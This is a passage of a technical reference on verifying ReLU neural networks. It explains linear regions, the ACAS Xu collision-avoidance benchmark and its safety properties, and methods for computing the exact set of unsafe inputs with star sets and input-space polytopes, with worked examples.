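# Computing the complete set of unsafe inputs of a ReLU network

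## ReLU networks, safety properties and the ACAS Xu networks

Neural network verification is the study of methods that prove statements about a trained network's behaviour on every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Most of the work concerns the yes-or-no question of whether any input in the range leads to an output that the designer has ruled out. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) gives a typical version, which is whether some x in a set of inputs I has its network output f(x) in a set of outputs O. An optimisation solver then finds one such x or establishes that there is none.

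A single unsafe input proves that a network has a fault, but only the complete set of unsafe inputs shows exactly how much of the input range the fault affects. This set can be computed exactly for networks built from the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, max(0, x). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces and computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, on each one. Within each piece, linear inequalities define the unsafe inputs, and the complete set is the union of these inputs across all pieces.

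### ReLU networks and linear regions

A feed-forward ReLU network sends its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies max(0, ·) to the result. The last layer usually omits this final step. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W and bias vectors b, the network computes

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

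A hidden neuron is on if the number that enters its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input records which neurons are on.

The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind much of the later work, shows how the pattern of on and off neurons affects the output. The network has one input x and two hidden neurons. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. (The text describes the output as identical to the input, but the equations give |x|, which equals x on the range from 0 to 1 that the example uses.) For positive x, the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the output is x. For negative x, the states swap and the output is −x. At x = 0 both are off. No input turns both on, since x would have to be positive and negative at once. The output is linear on each side of zero, and its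 slope changes at zero.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. An off neuron outputs 0 and an on neuron passes its input through unchanged, so once the pattern is fixed, the ReLU step in each layer amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every on neuron and a 0 for every off one. The formula above becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which multiplies out to Ax + c for one matrix A and one vector c.

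The inputs that share the pattern are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In the first layer, the number entering each neuron is an affine function of x, so requiring it to be positive (on) or at most zero (off) is a linear inequality. Where those inequalities hold, the numbers entering the second layer are also affine in x, so that layer adds more linear inequalities, and so on to the last hidden layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this by induction over the layers and work through an example with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons. The first layer receives x, y and −y, so its first two neurons are on when x > 0 and y > 0. The first neuron of the second layer then receives y − x and is on if y > x. The pattern with these three neurons on therefore belongs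 to the wedge x > 0, y > x, where the output is −x. When x is negative, the same second-layer neuron receives y alone. It therefore switches along y = x on one side of the vertical axis and along y = 0 on the other. Boundaries from deeper layers bend in this way where they meet boundaries from earlier ones.

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Equivalently, it is the convex hull of its vertices, the smallest convex set that contains them. Programs can store a polytope either way, but Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* that converting between the two descriptions takes a lot of computation, which affects the choice of algorithm. If the input domain is a polytope, the inputs that share one activation pattern also form a polytope, except that the set lacks the boundary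 points where an inequality is strict. These points can be counted as part of both neighbouring pieces, because a ReLU network is continuous and the affine functions on the two pieces agree where they meet.

Here, a linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues call that set an activation region and identify six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in earlier papers. Some authors merge neighbouring pieces on which the network computes the same function, which changes the count. The example with two inputs has seven activation patterns but only three distinct affine functions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) stress in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that merged pieces can also lose their convexity, whereas the set belonging to a single pattern is always convex. The definition by pattern is the practical one for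 computing unsafe inputs, because a linear-programming solver can handle a convex piece with an explicit list of inequalities.

### Safety properties and reachable sets

A safety property consists of an input domain and an unsafe output region. A network satisfies the property if no input in the domain gives an output in the unsafe region. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes both sets by linear inequalities, like nearly all work in this field. An input in the domain whose output is unsafe is a counterexample, and the unsafe input set is the set of all counterexamples.

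The exact reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces on the input domain. The property holds exactly when this set does not intersect the unsafe output region. An affine function maps a polytope to a polytope, so the exact reachable set is a finite union of polytopes, one for each linear region in the domain. Some of these polytopes may overlap or coincide.

The reachable set is a set of outputs. For the |x| network on the domain from −1 to 1, it is the interval from 0 to 1. If a safety property forbids outputs of 0.5 or more, the network violates it. The inputs 0.7 and −0.7 both produce the unsafe output 0.7, but the interval alone does not show which inputs produce that output.

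### The ACAS Xu networks

Almost every method for computing unsafe inputs has been tried on the same 45 small networks. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, still uses them as a benchmark. The 45 networks come from ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system issues turning advisories to an aircraft (the ownship) when another aircraft (the intruder) is near.

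Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain why ACAS Xu needed neural networks. Its designers computed the advisories by dynamic programming, which produces a table of scores for each possible advisory in each of millions of discrete situations. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, the table held 600 million numbers and took over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. A set of networks that approximates the table fits in less than 3 MB. This approximation also creates the safety problem, because a network accepts a continuum of inputs, which cannot be inspected one by one like the table's entries. Katz and colleagues note that an earlier practice, testing in 1.5 million simulated encounters, cannot rule out faulty inputs between the tested ones.

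Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until loss of vertical separation, τ, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That makes 45 combinations and 45 networks. The name N₂,₃ stands for the network for the second previous advisory (weak left) and the third value of τ (5 seconds). The other five quantities are the inputs of every network:

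- ρ, the distance from ownship to intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 300 in all, and five outputs. Each output is the score of one advisory: clear of conflict (COC, meaning that no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. In the benchmark networks, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues describes the origin of the benchmark, but the networks in that paper have 45 neurons per layer, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

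Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks, and the first four became the standard set. Properties 1 and 2 concern an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. Property 1 requires the COC score to stay at or below a fixed threshold, and property 2 requires that COC never be the worst-scored advisory. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder close by and directly ahead. In property 3 the intruder flies towards the ownship, and in property 4 it flies away more slowly than the ownship. Both require that the advisory not be COC.

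| Property | Input domain | Unsafe outputs | Networks in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | COC score above 1500 | all 45 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | COC score is the highest of the five | 36 (previous advisory not COC) |
| 3 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is the lowest of the five | 42 (all but N₁,₇, N₁,₈, N₁,₉) |
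| 4 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is the lowest of the five | 42 (the same) |

Where the table gives no limit, the input's general range applies. Property 7 leaves all five inputs free, so its domain covers the full ranges: distances up to 60,760 feet, angles from −π to π, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The domain of properties 1 and 2 is about one five-thousandth of the whole input box by volume. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so its domain has only four free dimensions and no five-dimensional volume, which any measurement of its unsafe inputs has to take into account.

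The unsafe output region is convex in all four properties. "COC is the lowest", for example, means that four linear inequalities hold together, one comparing COC with each other score. Some of the remaining six properties have unsafe regions that are not convex. Property 5, for instance, requires strong right to have the lowest score, so an output is unsafe if any of the other four scores is lower. The unsafe region is then a union of four half-spaces that one has to treat separately. Properties 1 and 2 share an input domain and therefore its linear regions, so a program can list those regions once and check both properties against the list.

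### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is sound if its answers are correct. When it reports that a property holds, no counterexample exists, and when it reports a counterexample, the network does give an unsafe output there. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of these two answers. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use this distinction to separate exact methods, which are sound and complete, from over-approximate methods, which compute a set that contains the reachable set and perhaps more. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, the property holds. If the two overlap, the method can't determine whether the property holds, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces.

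Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete as an algorithm on paper. Their program, however, uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Completeness guarantees an answer only given enough time, which can be long. On property 1, their program settled 41 networks at an average of more than two and a half hours each and timed out on the other four.

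A procedure that is complete in this sense may return only one of many counterexamples. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by letting candidate values temporarily violate the ReLU constraints and then repairing them. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. It halts as soon as one assignment satisfies every constraint. In the |x| example, Katz and colleagues search for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1, and the procedure returns x = 0.5. Every other input between 0.5 and 1 also satisfies the constraints, but the result does not show this.

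Such solvers are fast largely because they stop early. The method of Bak and colleagues follows polytopes through the network one neuron at a time, and it also stops at the first unsafe polytope. They compared two search orders on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, a total of 180 cases, with ten minutes for each. Going layer by layer across all polytopes solved about 90 cases, while following one polytope to the output before starting the next solved about 120. They attribute the gain mainly to the unsafe cases, where the second order often finds a violation early and can stop. A program that has to find every unsafe input cannot save time this way, because it still has to search the rest of the domain after the first violation.

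## What the complete unsafe input set is

Let D be the input domain of a safety property, U its unsafe output region and f the network. The unsafe input set is

B = {x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ U}.

The preimage of a set of outputs, written f⁻¹(U), contains every input that f maps into that set. The notation does not require f to have an inverse, so many inputs may share one output. The unsafe input set is therefore D ∩ f⁻¹(U), the part of the preimage that lies in the input domain. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls such an intersection a restricted preimage. A preimage need not involve safety. In the paper's running example, a network assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots, and the preimage of "lot 1 has the highest score" is the area that the network labels as lot 1.

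### Why it is a finite union of polytopes

Suppose that D is a polytope and that U is convex, with U = {y : Gy ≤ h} for some matrix G and vector h. Take an activation pattern p and let R_p be its linear region, including the boundary points. On R_p the network is a single affine function, A_p x + c_p. Substituting this into Gy ≤ h gives

(G A_p) x ≤ h − G c_p,

which is a list of linear inequalities on the input. This substitution is called pulling back the output constraint. The unsafe piece of the region is

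B_p = {x ∈ D ∩ R_p : (G A_p) x ≤ h − G c_p}.

B_p is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities (those of D, those of R_p and the ones just pulled back). It is bounded because D is, so it is a polytope, though often an empty one. Every input in D has some activation pattern, so every unsafe input lies in some B_p, and every point of a B_p is unsafe by construction. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so the unsafe input set is a finite union of polytopes, at most one for each linear region. A later section covers how many there can be.

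*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) derives the linear regions differently, using a larger space with a coordinate for each input and two for each neuron, its values before and after the ReLU. Each activation pattern defines a polyhedron in this space (like a polytope, but possibly unbounded), and projecting it onto the input coordinates gives the linear region. Adding the inequalities of D and U before projecting gives the unsafe piece instead. A solver can work in the larger space without multiplying out A_p.

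A network with two inputs shows what the union can look like. Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let outputs of 0.5 or more be unsafe. The four quadrants of the square are the linear regions.

| Neurons on | Output | Unsafe piece |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ | the quadrant without its corner near the origin, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| only the x₁ neuron | x₁ | the rectangle x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0 |
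| only the x₂ neuron | x₂ | the rectangle x₂ ≥ 0.5, x₁ ≤ 0 |
| neither | 0 | none |

Each piece is convex, but their union is not. The points (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5) are both unsafe, while their midpoint, (−0.25, −0.25), has output 0 and is safe. The three pieces form one connected area, whereas in the |x| network of the previous section, the same threshold on the domain from −1 to 1 gives two separate intervals, from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The number of pieces therefore does not determine the number of separate unsafe areas.

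### Unsafe output regions that are not convex

Designers often state what the outputs should do and leave the unsafe region implicit. Tran and colleagues, for instance, define the safe outputs as those with Cy ≤ d, where all the inequalities must hold together. An output is unsafe as soon as one of them fails, so with k inequalities the unsafe region is a union of k half-spaces:

U = {y : c₁·y > d₁} ∪ … ∪ {y : c_k·y > d_k}.

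A union of several half-spaces is usually not convex, unlike a single half-space. Property 5 of the ACAS Xu networks requires strong right to have the lowest score, so its set of unsafe outputs is such a union.

Within one linear region, each half-space becomes an inequality on the input, so the unsafe part of the region is a union of up to k polytopes. These polytopes can be disjoint. For example, if the network computes f(x) = x on a region from −1 to 1 and safe outputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the unsafe inputs are an interval at each end. The polytopes can also overlap. For property 5, they overlap wherever two advisories, say COC and weak left, both score lower than strong right. Adding up the volumes of the polytopes would count the shared inputs twice.

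Cutting the piece differently removes the overlap. The first polytope contains the inputs that violate inequality 1, the second those that satisfy inequality 1 but violate inequality 2, the third those that satisfy both but violate inequality 3, and so on. The union stays the same, and no input is in more than one polytope. Zhang and colleagues require the sets they compute to be disjoint unions of polytopes, which lets them add up the volumes directly.

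Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, allow the safe region to be a union of polyhedra. An output is then unsafe only if it lies outside all of them, so it must violate at least one inequality of each. Each choice of one violated inequality per polyhedron gives a convex part of the unsafe region. For example, a safe region made of two rectangles gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts, some of which may be empty. The unsafe input set is still a finite union of polytopes, but the bound of one polytope per linear region grows by a factor that depends only on the safety property.

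### Two published definitions

Tran and colleagues define the "complete counter input set" by constructing it. They store polytopes as star sets, each made up of a centre c, a list of basis vectors V = (v₁, …, vₘ) and a set of linear inequalities P. A star set contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients α₁, …, αₘ satisfy P. The exact reachable set is a union of such stars. Tran and colleagues intersect each star with the unsafe region, which adds inequalities on the coefficients, and write P̄ᵢ for the enlarged set of inequalities of the i-th star. The complete counter input set is the union of the stars ⟨c, V, P̄ᵢ⟩ for which P̄ᵢ has a solution, where c and V are the centre and basis of the original input domain. The next section explains why inequalities found at the output can select inputs in this way.

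The formula produces one star for each star of the reachable set. Since all the inequalities of a star must hold together, this works only if the unsafe region is convex. But under the paper's general definition of safety, Cy ≤ d, the unsafe region is a union of half-spaces whenever C has more than one row. In that case, one can apply the formula to each half-space and combine the results. The paper's demonstration uses a convex unsafe region, where the COC score is at least 15.8 and the strong right score is at most 15.09. On the network N₂,₈, with the input domain of property 4 (property 3 in the paper's numbering), 60 of the 421 stars in the reachable set meet this region, so the complete set of unsafe inputs is a union of 60 stars.

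Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, state conditions that the set has to meet. They write O_u for the unsafe outputs that the network actually produces on its input domain. The "unsafe input domain" is a finite union of subsets of the input domain such that

- every input inside the union has an output in O_u
- every input outside the union has an output that is not in O_u.

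In the preprint, the condition on inputs inside the union mistakenly has "not in" instead of "in". As printed, the two conditions together would mean that no input produces an unsafe output, but the definition assumes that some do. The accompanying text supports the correction, since it describes an area containing all the inputs that lead to a violation and no others.

The condition on inputs outside the union must also be limited to inputs in the domain, which the definition does not state. For example, if the |x| network has the domain from 0 to 1 and outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe, the input −0.7 is outside the domain, but its output of 0.7 is in O_u. With this limit and the correction, D ∩ f⁻¹(U) is the only set that meets both conditions. Unlike the star formula, these conditions hold for both convex and non-convex unsafe regions.

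### Two meanings of "complete"

The complete unsafe input set contains every counterexample. A complete verifier always determines whether a counterexample exists, but it does not necessarily compute this set, since a verifier such as Reluplex can stop after finding one counterexample.

However, a procedure that always finishes and returns the exact unsafe input set is also a complete verifier, since the property holds exactly when that set is empty. The set must be exact because the whole input domain also contains every counterexample, along with any safe inputs. Tran and colleagues use "complete" to mean that the set contains all the counterexamples and nothing else, and this reference uses the word in the same way.

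Zhang and colleagues apply "complete" to another kind of question, whether the outputs are acceptable on at least a given proportion of the input domain by volume. Their sound and complete algorithm answers it using approximations. If the required proportion is 90% and the algorithm has found acceptable inputs that fill 92% of the domain, it can answer yes without knowing how the network behaves on the remaining 8%. A method can therefore be complete for this question without computing the complete unsafe input set.

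### Samples, unsafe outputs and approximations

Tran and colleagues remark that random simulation can find a single counterexample efficiently, and more simulation will usually find more. But a finite sample has no volume, and it can miss a small piece of the unsafe set entirely. If a piece fills one hundred-thousandth of the domain, 10,000 uniformly random inputs will all miss it about 90% of the time.

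Samples are more useful for checking a computed set. If a program returns a set as B, a sampled counterexample outside that set proves that the program missed something, and a sampled safe input inside it proves that the program included too much. Evaluating the network once is enough to tell whether a sample is safe. This kind of check is weaker for a reachable set of outputs. Xiang and colleagues evaluated a small random network at 8,000 inputs and found every output inside the 1,250 polyhedra they had computed. This could have exposed a missing output but not a superfluous one, because showing that no input reaches a given output requires searching the whole domain.

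The size of O_u, the unsafe part of the reachable set, is also a poor guide to the size of the unsafe input set. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) on the domain from −1 to 1 and let outputs of 0 or less be unsafe. The reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1, and its unsafe part is the single value 0. Every input from −1 to 0 produces that value, so half the domain is unsafe. A small set of inputs can also produce a large unsafe part. The function 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.999) has the same reachable set on the same domain. If outputs of 0.1 or more are unsafe, 90% of the reachable interval is unsafe, but only the inputs from 0.9991 to 1 produce those outputs, which is 0.045% of the domain.

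An inner approximation is a subset of B, so it contains only counterexamples but may miss some. An outer approximation contains all of B and may also include safe inputs. Either can be far from B, since any finite sample of counterexamples is an inner approximation and the whole domain is an outer one. A non-empty inner approximation proves that the property fails, and an empty outer approximation proves that it holds.

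### Boundaries and pieces without volume

Authors differ on how to assign the boundary between two linear regions. Xiang and colleagues count a neuron with input 0 as off, while Yang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on face lattices, include the boundary in both regions. The choice does not change B, because a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0 under either rule. Gokavarapu proves that the polyhedra of two activation patterns meet only where every neuron that differs between the patterns has input 0, and that their intersection is a face of both. Neighbouring unsafe pieces can therefore share boundary points, so they are not strictly disjoint, but the shared points add no volume.

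Including the boundary of the unsafe output region can change the volume of the unsafe input set. In the ReLU(x) example, half the domain is unsafe if the property forbids y ≤ 0, but no input is unsafe if it forbids y < 0. On one linear region, an inequality g·y ≤ h becomes (gA)x ≤ h − g·c. If gA is not zero, the strict and non-strict versions differ only on a hyperplane, which has no volume. If gA is zero, g·y is constant on the region, so either the whole region satisfies the inequality or none of it does. When that constant equals h, the whole region satisfies g·y ≤ h, but none of it satisfies g·y < h.

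If the safe outputs satisfy Cy ≤ d, the unsafe ones satisfy strict inequalities, but the stars of Tran and colleagues allow only non-strict ones. Replacing > with ≥ gives an outer approximation. The extra inputs usually form a set of zero volume, but they can fill entire regions. For example, if a ReLU output is required to be at least 0, which is always true, the replacement marks every input that gives 0 as unsafe. Requiring the violation to be at least a small margin avoids these false alarms but gives an inner approximation, which leaves out smaller violations.

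Some unsafe input sets have zero volume. If the |x| network must output a positive number, its only counterexample is x = 0. Uniform random sampling from the interval finds it with probability zero, and 100% of inputs by volume are safe even though the property fails. The linear regions on either side of zero both yield the piece {0}, so a program that removes duplicates by discarding zero-volume pieces would lose the only counterexample.

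If strict inequalities define the unsafe region and the domain has full dimension, the unsafe input set is either empty or has positive volume. The network is continuous, so all inputs in the domain that are close enough to a counterexample are counterexamples too. The domain of ACAS Xu property 4 lacks full dimension, but the same argument applies if we measure volume in the four free inputs.

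## Recovering the unsafe inputs from exact reachable sets

Reachability methods push the input domain forward through the network and drop activation patterns that cannot occur on that domain. A program could in principle find the unsafe input set without this step, by solving the inequalities of the unsafe piece for every pattern. But a network with 300 hidden neurons has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and most of them never occur on the input domain. The exact methods in this section build on the polyhedral algorithm that Xiang and colleagues published in 2017.

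That algorithm computes the reachable set one layer at a time. The input to each layer is a union of polyhedra. For each polyhedron, the algorithm applies the layer's weights and biases and then goes through all 2ⁿ on/off patterns of the layer's n neurons. For every pattern, it keeps the part of the polyhedron where the pattern holds and sets the off coordinates to zero. The union of the results is the input to the next layer. Xiang and colleagues tried this on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. Of the first layer's 128 patterns, 20 occur on the input cube, and by the last hidden layer there are 1,250 polyhedra.

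For the case where some neurons are on and others off, the paper's final formula for the output set is missing a diagonal matrix. The derivation multiplies the layer's values by this matrix, which has a 0 for every off neuron. Without it, an off neuron would pass on its negative value instead of 0. The paper's drawing of the two-neuron case shows the correct set.

At the output, the algorithm intersects the polyhedra with the unsafe region and returns SAFE or UNSAFE. It describes each polyhedron by inequalities on the current layer's values and doesn't record which inputs produced it. Recovering the unsafe inputs requires the same forward computation, plus a record of the inputs that produced each set.

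### The forward computation

Tran and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues in their 2020 paper on face lattices, process a layer one neuron at a time instead of trying every on/off pattern. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the result. If a set lies entirely on the positive side of one neuron, the program skips every pattern in which that neuron is off. In a layer of seven neurons, a single test can rule out 64 of the 128 patterns.

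The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Start with a list that contains only the input domain.
2. Apply the layer's affine map, v ↦ Wv + b, to every set in the list.
3. Take the neurons in turn. For neuron i, test whether coordinate i takes both signs on the set. If it is never negative, leave the set as it is. If it is never positive, set the coordinate to zero throughout. If it takes both signs, split the set where the coordinate is zero, leave the positive side as it is, and set the coordinate to zero on the other side.
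4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then apply the affine map of the output layer.
5. Intersect each of the final sets with the unsafe output region.
6. Pull each non-empty intersection back to the input.

The rest of this section uses a small network as an example. The network's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. Its hidden values are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. Outputs of 1 or more are unsafe.

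The first affine map sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which turns the input square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first coordinate runs from −2 to 2, so the first neuron splits the diamond along the vertical axis. The right half stays as it is, and the left half collapses onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2).

The second neuron splits both sets again. The upper part of the right half, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), stays as it is. The lower part collapses to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). On the vertical axis, the upper half of the segment stays as it is and the lower half collapses to the point (0, 0).

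The output layer adds the two coordinates. The triangle and each of the two segments give the interval from 0 to 2, and the point gives 0. The exact reachable set is therefore the interval from 0 to 2. It overlaps the unsafe region between 1 and 2, so the network violates the property.

No set in the list affects any other, so several processors can share the work. Xiang and colleagues cut the time for their random network from 1,238 to 705 seconds by using a four-core processor. Yang and colleagues found that Python's multiprocessing package copies the parent program's memory every time it starts parallel work, which adds a lot of overhead if it happens at every layer and the list is long. They therefore compute the sets up to a chosen layer first and then follow each one to the output in parallel, so Python copies the memory only once.

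### What the output set leaves out

In the example, three of the four final sets are the same interval, so an output of 1.5 could come from any of them. The inputs that produce 1.5 form a bent line from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75), then to (0.75, −0.75), and then to (0.5, −1).

This network loses information at the ReLU step and again at the output layer. The inputs (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1) both have x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative for both, so the ReLU step gives them the same hidden values, (1.5, 0). The inputs that turn both neurons off form a triangle of area 1 in the input square, and the whole triangle maps to (0, 0). The output layer then reduces two numbers to one, so the hidden values (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1.5) all give 1.5.

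Neither step has an inverse, so a program can't start from the output interval and undo the layers one by one. It has to keep track of which part of the input domain each set came from and which affine function produced it. In principle, it could store only the activation pattern, which determines both when combined with the network's weights and takes 300 bits per region for an ACAS Xu network. But it would then have to rebuild the inequalities whenever it needed them. The two methods below instead keep the inequalities that the forward computation has already produced.

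### Tracking inputs with star sets

Tran and colleagues need two rules to move a star, with its centre c, basis vectors vⱼ and inequalities P on the coefficients αⱼ, through a network. An affine map changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvⱼ, and leaves P alone. Intersecting the star with a half-space {z : H·z ≤ g} leaves the centre and the basis alone and adds one inequality to P,

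(HV)α ≤ g − H·c,

where V is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors.

These rules also cover the ReLU step. Splitting a star at zero means intersecting it with each of two half-spaces, so each part gains one inequality. Setting coordinate i to zero is an affine map whose matrix is the identity with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by 0. No step introduces a new coefficient or changes the meaning of an existing one.

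In one branch of the example, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The input square is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1, so α₁ and α₂ are the two inputs.

| Step | Basis vectors | Inequality added to P |
|---|---|---|
| input square | (1, 0), (0, 1) | −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 |
| first affine map | (1, 1), (1, −1) | none |
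| first neuron on | (1, 1), (1, −1) | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 |
| second neuron off | (1, 0), (1, 0) | α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 |
| output layer | 1, 1 | none |
| output at least 1 | 1, 1 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 |

After the second neuron, the two basis vectors coincide, so the hidden values depend only on α₁ + α₂ and no longer determine α₁ and α₂ individually. The inequalities in P still involve α₁ and α₂ separately, so the star keeps the information that the ReLU step removes from the hidden values.

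The last step is to combine the final list of inequalities with the original centre and basis. In the example, this gives the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, which is a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0, 1). This is why the formula of Tran and colleagues for the complete counter input set combines the centre and basis of the input domain with inequalities found at the output.

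A star's coefficients can be variables other than the inputs. ACAS Xu property 4 leaves only four inputs free, so a star needs four basis vectors, and a program can measure the volume of the unsafe pieces in the space of the four coefficients.

An exact star never gains variables, and it gains at most one inequality for each neuron. The star for a five-dimensional box starts with ten inequalities. After the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, it has at most 310, and the unsafe condition for property 3, "COC is the lowest", adds four more. Checking whether a region contains an unsafe input is therefore a linear feasibility problem with five variables and at most 314 inequalities.

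To decide which neurons need a split, Tran and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate when a star enters a layer. They compute these ranges only once per layer, which can lead to unnecessary splits. For example, the two neurons of the |x| network on the domain from −1 to 1 receive x and −x. Both ranges include both signs, so the algorithm splits at both neurons and produces four stars. No input makes x and −x negative together, so one of the four is empty, and the star with both neurons on contains only x = 0. An empty star contributes no unsafe inputs, but carrying it through later layers wastes time. A star is empty exactly when its inequalities have no solution, and Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, list the emptiness test among the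 basic star operations.

Tran and colleagues also have a faster, approximate version that never splits a star. Suppose that the value z entering a neuron runs from l < 0 to u > 0. The approximate version represents the neuron's output by a new coefficient β, with

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities define a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU on that range. The final inequalities involve the β's as well as the original coefficients. One input is compatible with many values of β, so restoring the original centre and basis no longer gives the unsafe inputs.

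In the worked example, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so under the approximation their outputs can be as high as (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These add up to x₁ + 2, which is at least 1 everywhere in the square. The approximation therefore allows an unsafe output at every input, although most of the square is safe. Antal and colleagues accordingly say that the exact algorithm can produce counterexamples and that the relaxed one is unsuited to producing them.

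### Tracking inputs with a polytope, a matrix and a vector

Yang and colleagues keep the input side and the network side apart. They attach to each set a triple ⟨Q, M, d⟩, where Q is a polytope inside the input domain and the set at the current layer is

{Mx + d : x ∈ Q}.

The computation starts with Q = D, M the identity matrix and d = 0. An affine layer changes M to WM and d to Wd + b. At neuron i, the program tests the sign of mᵢ·x + dᵢ, where mᵢ is the i-th row of M. This is an affine function of the network's input, so the program can split Q itself along the hyperplane mᵢ·x + dᵢ = 0. Both parts keep the same M and d, except that on the side where mᵢ·x + dᵢ < 0, the program replaces the i-th row of M and the i-th entry of d with zeros.

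All the splitting happens in the input space, where the polytopes never collapse to a lower dimension. In the example, the inputs that turn both neurons off remain a full triangle in the record, even though M becomes the zero matrix.

At the output, suppose that the unsafe region is the half-space a·y + c ≤ 0. Substituting y = Mx + d gives

(aM)x + (a·d + c) ≤ 0,

and the part of Q that satisfies this inequality is the unsafe piece. If several inequalities define the unsafe region, each one cuts Q further. This is the same substitution as in the previous section, where A_p and c_p stood for the matrix and the vector of an activation pattern p. The forward computation supplies both for every pattern that occurs, so nobody has to guess the pattern first.

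In the example, y ≥ 1 becomes −y + 1 ≤ 0, so a = −1 and c = 1. The vector d stays at zero because all the biases are zero. When both neurons are on, the hidden layer has the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer adds the rows to give M = (2, 0). The formula then gives −2x₁ + 1 ≤ 0, or x₁ ≥ 0.5. The other regions work in the same way:

| Neurons on | Corners of Q | Output | Pulled-back condition | Corners of the unsafe piece | Area |
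|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| first only | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0.25 |
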